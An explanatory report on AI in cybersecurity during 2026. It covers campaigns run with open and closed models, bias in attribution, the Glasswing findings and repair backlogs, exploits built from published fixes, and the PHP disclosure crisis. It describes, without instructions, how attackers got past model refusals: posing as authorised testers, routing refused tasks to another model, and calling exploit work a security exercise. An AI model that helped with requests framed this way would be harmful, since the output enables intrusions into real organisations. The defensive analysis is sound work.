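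Outside researchers also benefit from open weights. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Epoch AI did not need Z.ai's permission to do this, and other researchers can repeat the work with the same weights.

Attackers value much the same freedoms. If they run a model themselves, nobody logs their requests or bans them, and they can keep a copy that works well and modify it. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations by posing as authorised security testers. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reported that Anthropic's systems eventually detected the attacks. The company banned the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities. If the group had run an open model privately, no developer could have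 warned the victims.

Developers can try to make their models more useful to defenders and less useful to attackers. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November 2026, reported that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that decisions about development can shape the balance between attackers and defenders. Favoring defenders is probably easier for some tasks than others. A model can get better at writing fixes without becoming more dangerous, but getting better at finding flaws helps both sides.

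### Which models attackers used in autumn 2026

The most prominent case involving an open model is a campaign by Vapor Panda, the security company CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese-linked espionage group. In the 11 days from 17 October 2026, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms.

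Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. ARTEX can use models from different companies. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, CrowdStrike found that the group ran it mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

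A human operator chose the targets and stepped in with instructions. The agents used familiar techniques. In one intrusion, they used keys taken from a 2022 export of a Greek government body's mail-server directory, and the body had probably not changed those keys since. The speed was new, with a CrowdStrike executive saying that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The same article gives a figure of 200 targets, but CrowdStrike put the number of compromised organisations at about 140, some with only moderate confidence, and confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in at nine of them.

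A different attacker used ARTEX against South Korean financial organisations in late September and early October. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 in other sessions. It probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller or similar intermediary, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. If so, the attacker lacked the main protection that open weights offer, because whoever ran the model could have kept logs. Since attackers can use open-weight models through intermediaries, CrowdStrike's identification of DeepSeek in the Vapor Panda case doesn't by itself establish whether that group ran the model on its own machines.

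Attackers apparently relied mostly on closed models in a campaign against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The security company Straiker attributed the campaign to CyberCartel, a criminal group active since at least 2012. SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* reports that the group used Grok to gather information about the targets, four agents based on Claude to look for the best way to attack, and another Claude model to direct the operation. If Claude refused a task, the system passed it to Moonshot AI's Kimi, and if Kimi also refused, the system used ready-made malicious software.

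The evidence for this campaign is weaker than for Vapor Panda's. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* points out that the figure of 400 institutions counts targets and that nobody has independently verified Straiker's findings across them, though some headlines treat all 400 as robbed. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) says that outsiders still need to corroborate who was responsible and how much damage they did. Straiker did find a database of 4,493 records that included passwords and account numbers, and Anthropic revoked the credential the group had used to access Claude.

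In another case, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched the agents try more than 1,200 sites for a total of roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful breach. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* says the campaign "appeared" to use DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

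An attacker's use of Claude Code doesn't prove that a Claude model did any of the work. In the South Korean case, the attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok inside Claude Code. The security company Deepwatch describes another campaign in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands.

| Target | Open-weight models | Closed models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
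| Over 200 organisations (Vapor Panda) | DeepSeek, mainly | Unclear | CrowdStrike identified DeepSeek but not the second model |
| South Korean finance | DeepSeek, mainly, and GLM-5.3 | Grok | The attacker's own files name the models |
| Over 100 companies (NorForge) | DeepSeek | Possibly Claude | Apparent use only |
| Over 400 Latin American institutions (CyberCartel) | Kimi, as a fallback | Claude and Grok | One company's findings, not independently verified |
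| Refrigeration in French supermarkets | None identified | None identified | Speculation that the attackers used AI at all |

The last row comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that the attackers used AI. Microsoft has also found ARTEX in attacks by another Chinese-linked group, Storm-0940. ARTEX works with many models, so its presence doesn't show which kind of model the group used.

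Open models clearly contributed to real intrusions, but it is much less clear that the attacks would have failed without them. CyberCartel got a lot of help from closed models by claiming to be an authorised testing team. But the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese hackers wanted Western models and considered their safeguards laborious to get around. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, they preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap, fairly capable and easy to adapt. Without open models, some of these groups would probably have attacked fewer targets or spent more on each one.

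### How selection distorts attribution

Known cases of misuse are likely to underrepresent open models, because a company that runs a closed model can spot misuse in its own logs, while an attacker with a private copy of an open model may leave no record that anyone else can see. Suppose 100 attackers use a closed service and 100 run an open model privately. The service's owner detects 40 of the first group, and one in ten of the remaining 160 attackers leaves files on an exposed server. Investigators would then learn of 46 attackers who used the closed model and 10 who used the open one, although the true numbers were equal.

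Other selection effects can also exaggerate the role of open models. Fagerland found his cases by scanning the web for exposed copies of one open-source tool, Cairn, so he could find only people who used it. TeamT5 studies Chinese groups, and DeepSeek is popular among them. In the South Korean case, researchers knew the models' names because the attacker had left directories open to the public. More careful attackers may prefer different models, but it is not known which ones.

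Selection also affects apparent trends. The Vanguard USA reports that CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over. Part of that rise may be real, and part may come from investigators learning to recognise ARTEX. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to publicise the most alarming cases. These figures can't show what share of AI-assisted attacks relies on open weights.

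### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Nathan Lambert, who had claimed that the model crossed Mythos Preview's threshold, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had accidentally become public in April. He expected that there would have been more incidents, but as a faster version of an existing problem rather than a new kind of disaster. In his view, people who warned that open models would cripple the world's computer systems had made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong.

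A wave of serious flaws and hacks followed, which some experts called Black October. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim. He largely stood by it but admitted that he was nervous and should have defined "fine". He now expects an expensive and difficult change in how companies work with software, but thinks people will manage it. He also emphasises that a flaw is only one part of an attack. An attacker using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

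The warnings he was answering date from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, which Lambert considers a more reasonable description. In October, Mowshowitz compared the PHP episode to the millennium bug, which did little damage because people had worked hard to prevent it.

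That comparison shows the main weakness in Lambert's argument. GLM-5.3's weights came out nearly five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and selected companies had used that time to find and fix flaws. A calm September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if an open release in April had given attackers the model on the same day as everyone else. GLM-5.3 is also weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so its release was a milder test.

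Lambert's own earlier writing supports this objection. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it a blessing that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones can do. An open-weight Mythos in April would have removed that delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly counts on closed models' lead of about six months to give people time to prepare for the danger of an AI takeover. Both writers are fairly relaxed about open models partly because of the delay, so their arguments give little reason to be relaxed about a release without one.

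Black October doesn't prove Lambert's critics right either. Researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models, as Mother Jones stresses, and the autumn's attackers used a mixture of models. Chinese hackers had also achieved a good deal with models far less capable than Mythos Preview. The security writer Tom Uren had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that open models were already so useful to attackers that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference. If ordinary open models can already exploit old passwords and unpatched servers quickly, a stronger one might add less than people fear, though it might still add a lot against organisations that have done everything else right.

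Researchers could estimate what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had been released in April 2026. They could give a model of similar ability to a team with the skills of an ordinary criminal group and have the team attack widely used programs as they stood on 7 April. They would then count the working attacks that fixes made over the next five months would have stopped, and check how many hospitals, utilities and banks had been running the vulnerable versions. Finding many practical attacks on such organisations would count heavily against Lambert's view, while finding few would support it.

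Lambert's prediction about open models in general has to be tested differently, by the damage that follows once an open model matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts, such as attacks that shut down hospitals, power or payments in several places for days. Lambert would be wrong if such attacks became clearly more common and investigators established that the attackers had relied on open weights for help they would not have got from closed models. If investigators looked for such a rise for a year and found none, his opponents' prediction would have failed.

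## Finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them

The argument that better hacking tools eventually favour defenders depends on somebody repairing the flaws those tools find. During 2026, AI companies gave early access to their strongest models to selected defenders, who found thousands of serious flaws. Repairs came much more slowly, especially in free software maintained by volunteers, because a person still has to check most findings and approve the fixes. Programmers can avoid part of this work by using languages and methods that rule out whole classes of flaw.

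### From discovery to repair

Finding flaws has sped up the most. A model can read code and look for places where unexpected input would do damage. It can also set up fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of random or malformed inputs and records the crashes. The security company Trail of Bits says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for zlib, a widely used compression library, in one day, a job that once took skilled researchers weeks.

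Somebody then has to confirm the flaw by reproducing it, check that an attacker could reach the faulty code, judge how serious the flaw is and find out whether anyone has already reported it. Models help by writing an input that triggers the flaw, or even a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, built an exploit for the cryptography library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. But a crash that only the machine's administrator can cause may be harmless, and whether it counts as a flaw depends on how the maintainers expect people to use the program.

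The finder next reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, who usually get 90 days to repair it before the details become public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. A shorter deadline leaves less time for someone else's model to find the same flaw, but also less time for volunteer maintainers to fix it.

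A model can often draft the repair as well. The maintainer has to decide whether the draft removes the cause or only blocks the input described in the report, and whether it breaks programs that rely on the old behaviour. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

The last step is testing the repair. A program can rerun the input that caused the fault and all the project's existing tests within minutes, and a model can write new tests or try to get around the repair. These tests catch only the mistakes that a person or model thought to look for, so a maintainer normally reviews the change before releasing it, after which users still have to install it.

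### A measured test of automatic repair

In August 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which tested how much of this process machines could do without human help. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzing. The systems had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs.

According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, so other defenders can use them.

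These results show that a machine could already draft many repairs cheaply in 2025. They are weaker evidence of how many of those repairs a maintainer would accept. The competition judged a patch mainly by whether it stopped the fault and passed the tests, whereas a maintainer will have to look after the code for years. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because the organisers needed a reliable way to check that each one worked.

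### What Project Glasswing found and what people fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme of restricted access to Mythos Preview, with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and seven other partners. It also let more than 40 further organisations use the model, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. That June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

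By late May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their software that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them this serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws, and the gap between finding and fixing them is much wider there. Its latest counts, dated 2 November, cover a year of findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

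| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of everything the models had flagged. The share of reported flaws that were patched had risen from 6% in June, when the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found 97 patches for 1,596 reports on the same dashboard. But the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many of the reports were recent, so some patches were probably still in progress.

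The outside firms confirmed 94% of the reviewed findings, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings for review first, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. And 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without this review.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, considers the results a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger omits many details until a flaw's disclosure deadline has passed, which probably explains part of the difference from Anthropic's count of 629. By either count, most of the reported flaws still have no fix.

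Garrity also traced 442 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of the flaws. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers found them, which is the purpose of the project. The figure is weak evidence for either reading because attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws in any year.

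Garrity's warning about duplicates is better supported. He had said that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else finds the flaw first, and duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes many of these duplicates to Anthropic's models reporting the same flaw more than once, which is less worrying but would still have wasted maintainers' time.

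Outsiders can check little of this. Responding to the May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic asked readers to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that when it reveals the details, anyone can check that it hasn't changed them, but outsiders can't tell from a fingerprint whether an unrevealed flaw is real or serious.

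### Patch the Planet and the warnings before GLM-5.3

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, similarly lets selected security researchers use GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*. Its open-source part tries to avoid overwhelming maintainers with reports. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that security engineers review the findings first and help with the patches. The maintainers decide what goes into their code.

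Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's engineers found hundreds of bugs in the first week, and sent 64 proposed code changes and 51 written reports to 19 projects. A finished change saves the maintainer more work than a description of the problem. But the flaw remains until the maintainer accepts the change, and the engineers' time limits how many projects they can help. OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, has scanned over 30 million code changes in more than 30,000 projects, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*, but that figure doesn't show how many flaws were fixed.

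A developer of open weights can at least warn people before it publishes a model. In August 2026, Z.ai let trusted partners use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks between its announcement and the planned release of its weights. Meanwhile, it was notifying the open-source projects in which it had found flaws, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company said experts had reviewed the 2,436 findings and removed duplicates, and it rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity.

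This is a sensible form of staged release, but two weeks is short. Maintainers took that long on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and the usual period is 90 days. Some projects may have heard from Z.ai before the announcement, but any that had not finished their repairs by the end of August faced attackers who could download the same model and search the same code. A developer could give more protection by waiting until the most widely used projects had released their fixes, although one unresponsive project could then delay the release indefinitely. All the figures are Z.ai's own, and they don't include how many flaws had a fix when the weights came out.

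### Why maintainers can't keep up

OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source code makes up 70 to 90% of modern software. Small teams maintain many of the important projects, often without pay. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

False reports make this worse, because a maintainer may need as long to reject a bad report as to confirm a good one. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, has received both kinds from people using AI. In 2025 he praised an outside researcher whose AI-assisted reports led to dozens of fixes. Early in 2026 he ended the project's cash rewards for reporting flaws because people were sending in so many worthless AI-generated reports.

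Stenberg received 45 reports from Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 covered in the published results, 19 were not security flaws, six were real but low-severity, and nine still awaited a decision. So about a quarter of the reports he had decided on were valid, compared with 94% of those that Anthropic's outside firms reviewed.

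The two figures are compatible. The firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers would not bother to fix it. People have also searched curl's code for flaws for many years, so fewer real ones remain. A tool that raises the same number of false alarms in every project will look worse in a well-checked one. Suppose it raises 20 false alarms in each of two projects, and finds 80 real flaws in the first and five in the second. Then 80% of the reports the first maintainer receives are correct, compared with 20% for the second.

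The maintainer spends time checking the reports, even the ones they reject. If checking one takes two hours, 45 reports take 90 hours. A volunteer with ten hours a week would spend nine weeks checking them before starting any repairs.

Anthropic says its own capacity for checking findings is also limited. In October it launched a free scanner that searches maintainers' code at their request and leaves them to check the results. Garrity objects that this moves the work of checking onto the people Glasswing promised to help. Maintainers at least choose when to request a scan, and they know their code better than an outside firm does.

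Companies repair their own software much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These companies pay engineers to make repairs and don't have to persuade an outside maintainer to accept them. Open-source repairs are therefore slow mostly because people lack time, and a model that is better at finding flaws will add to the backlog unless it also helps people clear it.

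The whole industry has more published flaws to deal with. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published in 2026 by early November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Anthropic accounts for only about 0.5% of the 2026 total. Many of the flaws had existed for years, and attackers may already have known some of them, so the rise doesn't mean that software has become twice as dangerous. But security teams have to check each published flaw, and attackers can learn from it what to try on machines that nobody has updated.

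### Ruling out whole classes of flaw

The most established way to reduce the number of flaws awaiting repair is to write software in a memory-safe language. In older languages such as C and C++, the programmer decides how much memory to set aside for each piece of data. If the program writes past the end of that space, an attacker may be able to overwrite something important and take control. A memory-safe language such as Rust rejects most code that could do this, or stops the program before it does any damage. Anthropic's dashboard lists public CVE records for 95 flaws, about two-thirds of which are memory errors of this kind.

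A company can gain a lot from memory-safe languages without rewriting all its old code. The best-known evidence comes from Android, where Google began writing much of the new code in these languages and left most of the old code alone. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The share fell so much because memory errors are concentrated in recently written code, while people gradually find and fix those in older code.

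Memory-safe languages don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. One critical flaw on Anthropic's list let attackers skip the login of the messaging program Rocket.Chat and act as an administrator, and a programmer could make the same mistake in any language.

Formal verification can also rule out some logical mistakes. Programmers specify exactly what the code should do, then prove mathematically that it does this for every possible input, not just the ones somebody tests. A computer checks each step of the proof. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system core. In another DARPA project, professional hackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break into the rest of the system, because seL4 kept the parts separate.

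Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much labor. The first seL4 proof, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years, including the development of new methods. It covered fewer than 10,000 lines of C, whereas large programs have millions of lines.

AI may make it much less work to prove that software is correct. In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, a programming language that can check proofs, had Claude rewrite the zlib library in Lean and prove that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The researcher Kiran Gopinathan then fuzzed the new version. He found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof relied on, and a way to crash a part of the library that nobody had verified. The proof was correct, but it did not cover either of these parts. zlib is also a favourable case, because it is much easier to say precisely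 what a compression library should do than what a hospital's records system should do.

Old code remains the main difficulty for both methods. Anthropic says its models can help rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, but a translated program has to behave exactly as its users expect, including in undocumented ways. A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes into code that had worked for decades.

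Defenders can also protect old code with less work by making less of it reachable. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic had Claude search 25 large open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. In the remote-access program OpenSSH, anyone could send data to about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before the program checked whether the feature was on. It was off by default. After the fix, people who had not logged in could no longer reach about 20% of the code. The fix keeps people without an account from exploiting flaws in that code, even flaws nobody has found yet.

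### Who doesn't get the best tools

Project Glasswing had invited roughly 200 organisations by June, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Those left out still benefit when a partner repairs software they also use. A small hospital is safer if Microsoft fixes Windows and the hospital installs the update. But nobody in the programme will look for flaws in a booking system that a local firm wrote for that hospital.

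Anthropic has since tried to give more defenders the results without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which business customers can have the stronger Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model for an exploit. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The scanning arrangement reaches many more people at lower risk, but they still depend on a supplier. In June, for example, Anthropic had to cut off its customers for a time after the US government applied export controls to its newest models.

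Anyone can use open models without an invitation, and nobody can switch them off. Z.ai released a scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside GLM-5.3, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that the model could give companies a cheaper way to look for flaws. GLM-5.3 is also closer in capability to the restricted models than Z.ai's figures suggested. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a complete exploit for Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

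This closes much of the gap for an organisation that has capable engineers but no invitation to Glasswing, such as a software company in a country it has not reached. But the organisation gets the model only once the weights are public, when attackers have it too, so it loses the head start that Glasswing's partners had. A volunteer with ten hours a week gains much less, because someone still has to check the free scanner's reports.

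## Getting repairs installed and limiting the damage of intrusions

After maintainers repair a flaw, the fix still has to reach the machines that need it. Until then, the fix can help attackers, because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the new code with the old. In autumn 2026, an open-weight model turned unreleased Firefox fixes into working attacks, and repairing two flaws in PHP became an international emergency. Organisations that can't install a fix in time need other ways to keep intruders out or limit what they can do.

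### How a published fix helps attackers

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. In open-source projects, it often begins well before a release, because developers add the fix to the public code first and test it together with other changes. Users then take more time to install the new version. Few attackers used to have the expertise to write an exploit within the gap.

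By June 2026, the strongest closed models could do much of the work of turning a software fix into an exploit. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. It also succeeded with 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, so hiding the code doesn't reliably protect users.

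Suppose a fix appears in public code seven days before the release that contains it, and a user installs that release two days later. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, the user is exposed for

$$7 + 2 - 2 = 7 \text{ days}$$

Shipping the release after three days would cut the exposure to three days. If the developers kept the fix private until release day, the user would install it just as the attacker finished.

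### Epoch AI's Firefox and Chrome experiment

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on this problem. The model broke into all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it could use only what was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12. The resulting web page took a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

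Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A newcomer would therefore pay far more than $1,000 for a first attack, while a group with a working setup could try each new release for roughly that price.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's normal protections, so the six successes don't show that a published fix alone is enough for an attack. Epoch told Mozilla about the second flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. This should make later attacks harder until somebody finds a substitute.

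GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on that attempt too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a newer open model might succeed. They note that no company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked their requests, which they had presented as a security exercise.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

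Epoch studied fixes that developers had not yet released. In the PHP case, most of the difficulty was getting a finished fix to tens of millions of servers.

The PHP Foundation had known about an underlying weakness in PHP since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit it or repair it. At the foundation's request, the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif found an exploitable flaw on 11 August and that OpenAI's researchers found it the same day. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that Google's security company Wiz independently found that flaw and a related one. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The repair took about two months because it required major changes to the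 core of PHP.

PHP's developers planned to release the fix on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of what happened instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* describes what Amazon saw on the decoy servers it runs to study attackers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy |
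| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 19:30 | PHP announces a critical fix and brings the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack, and copies spread |
| 21 October, from about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys record more attempts |
| 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes packages that contain the fix |
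| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

At least one leak was an honest mistake. A consultant who posted the catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News apologised and said the person who gave them to him had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended his company's early release, which he said had gone to the public as well as to customers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while most users still couldn't get it.

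Security agencies told organisations to disconnect systems they couldn't patch immediately. Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation took services offline, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026). ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* notes that Australia's signals agency took down the website that carried its advice.

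Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and eventually millions. Few are known to have succeeded. The best-documented campaign took control of 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Palo Alto's researchers had also linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP flaws but withdrew the claim.

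The number is low partly because operating systems randomise where a program's code sits in memory, which makes this kind of attack unreliable. Servers also differ in how their operators built and configured PHP, so an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target. Hacktron, a security company, found that leading closed models could do this in hours, while the open models it tested could not. The PHP flaws therefore became public before open models had caught up on this skill. Hacktron expects the gap to shrink, in which case a similar leak next year could do more damage.

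PHP's developers released ready-made fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, they published source code that others had to turn into an installable update, according to the project's *News Archive* (2026). Volunteers and commercial suppliers then packaged fixes for versions as old as 5.5. This mattered because about 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that revealed their version were running 8.1 or older, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*.

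### Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready

Coordinated disclosure worked for about ten weeks, while PHP's developers and a few partners prepared the repair. It failed as the release approached and more people heard about the flaws. Suppose everyone who hears a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it. With ten people, it gets out about 10% of the time. With 50, the chance is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

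But a supplier that gets no advance notice can't have an update ready on the day of disclosure. After the emergency, OpenAI proposed choosing who gets early notice based on how many others an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers would make the final decision. OpenAI did not settle how to weigh wider notice against the risk of a leak, and it also asked whether scanners might one day repair other people's servers.

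Advance notice of a security release is useful even without technical details. PHP's announcement gave operators about 18 hours to prepare, and Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised them to list the machines that run PHP and find out who updates them. That may be enough time for a web company with staff on duty, but a hospital that depends on an outside supplier can do little in 18 hours.

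Secrecy also protects people less when a hint is enough to rediscover a flaw. Mowshowitz quotes Chainguard's chief executive as saying that his company found the flaw on the night it first heard something was coming, by asking a leading model to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Nobody has explained how the attacker of 17 October knew what to try. Ten weeks of secrecy was probably still justified, since publishing in August would have exposed every server when no repair existed. But maintainers should expect flaws to stay secret for less time than they used to, and prepare a version of the fix they can release at short notice.

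Companies that filter traffic for websites face a similar choice. A new rule can protect customers before they patch, but attackers can test which requests it blocks and infer what the flaw is. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticises another supplier for switching on such a rule before the fix was out. Fastly is a competitor, so it has an interest in the criticism, but its technical point is sound.

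### How quickly attacks begin and fixes arrive

The available figures measure different things, and they are much better for browsers and web servers than for hospitals and factories.

| System | Signs of how fast attackers can act | How fixes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit from a published fix (Firefox tests) | Weekly releases, which normally install themselves |
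| Company web servers | First attempt four days before the official fix (PHP) | Nearly half of affected organisations still vulnerable after a week |
| Hospitals | Worldwide attack 59 days after the fix (WannaCry, 2017) | Often weeks or months, once a device's supplier approves |
| Industrial equipment | 28 minutes to develop working exploits (laboratory test, 2026) | Often at the next planned shutdown |

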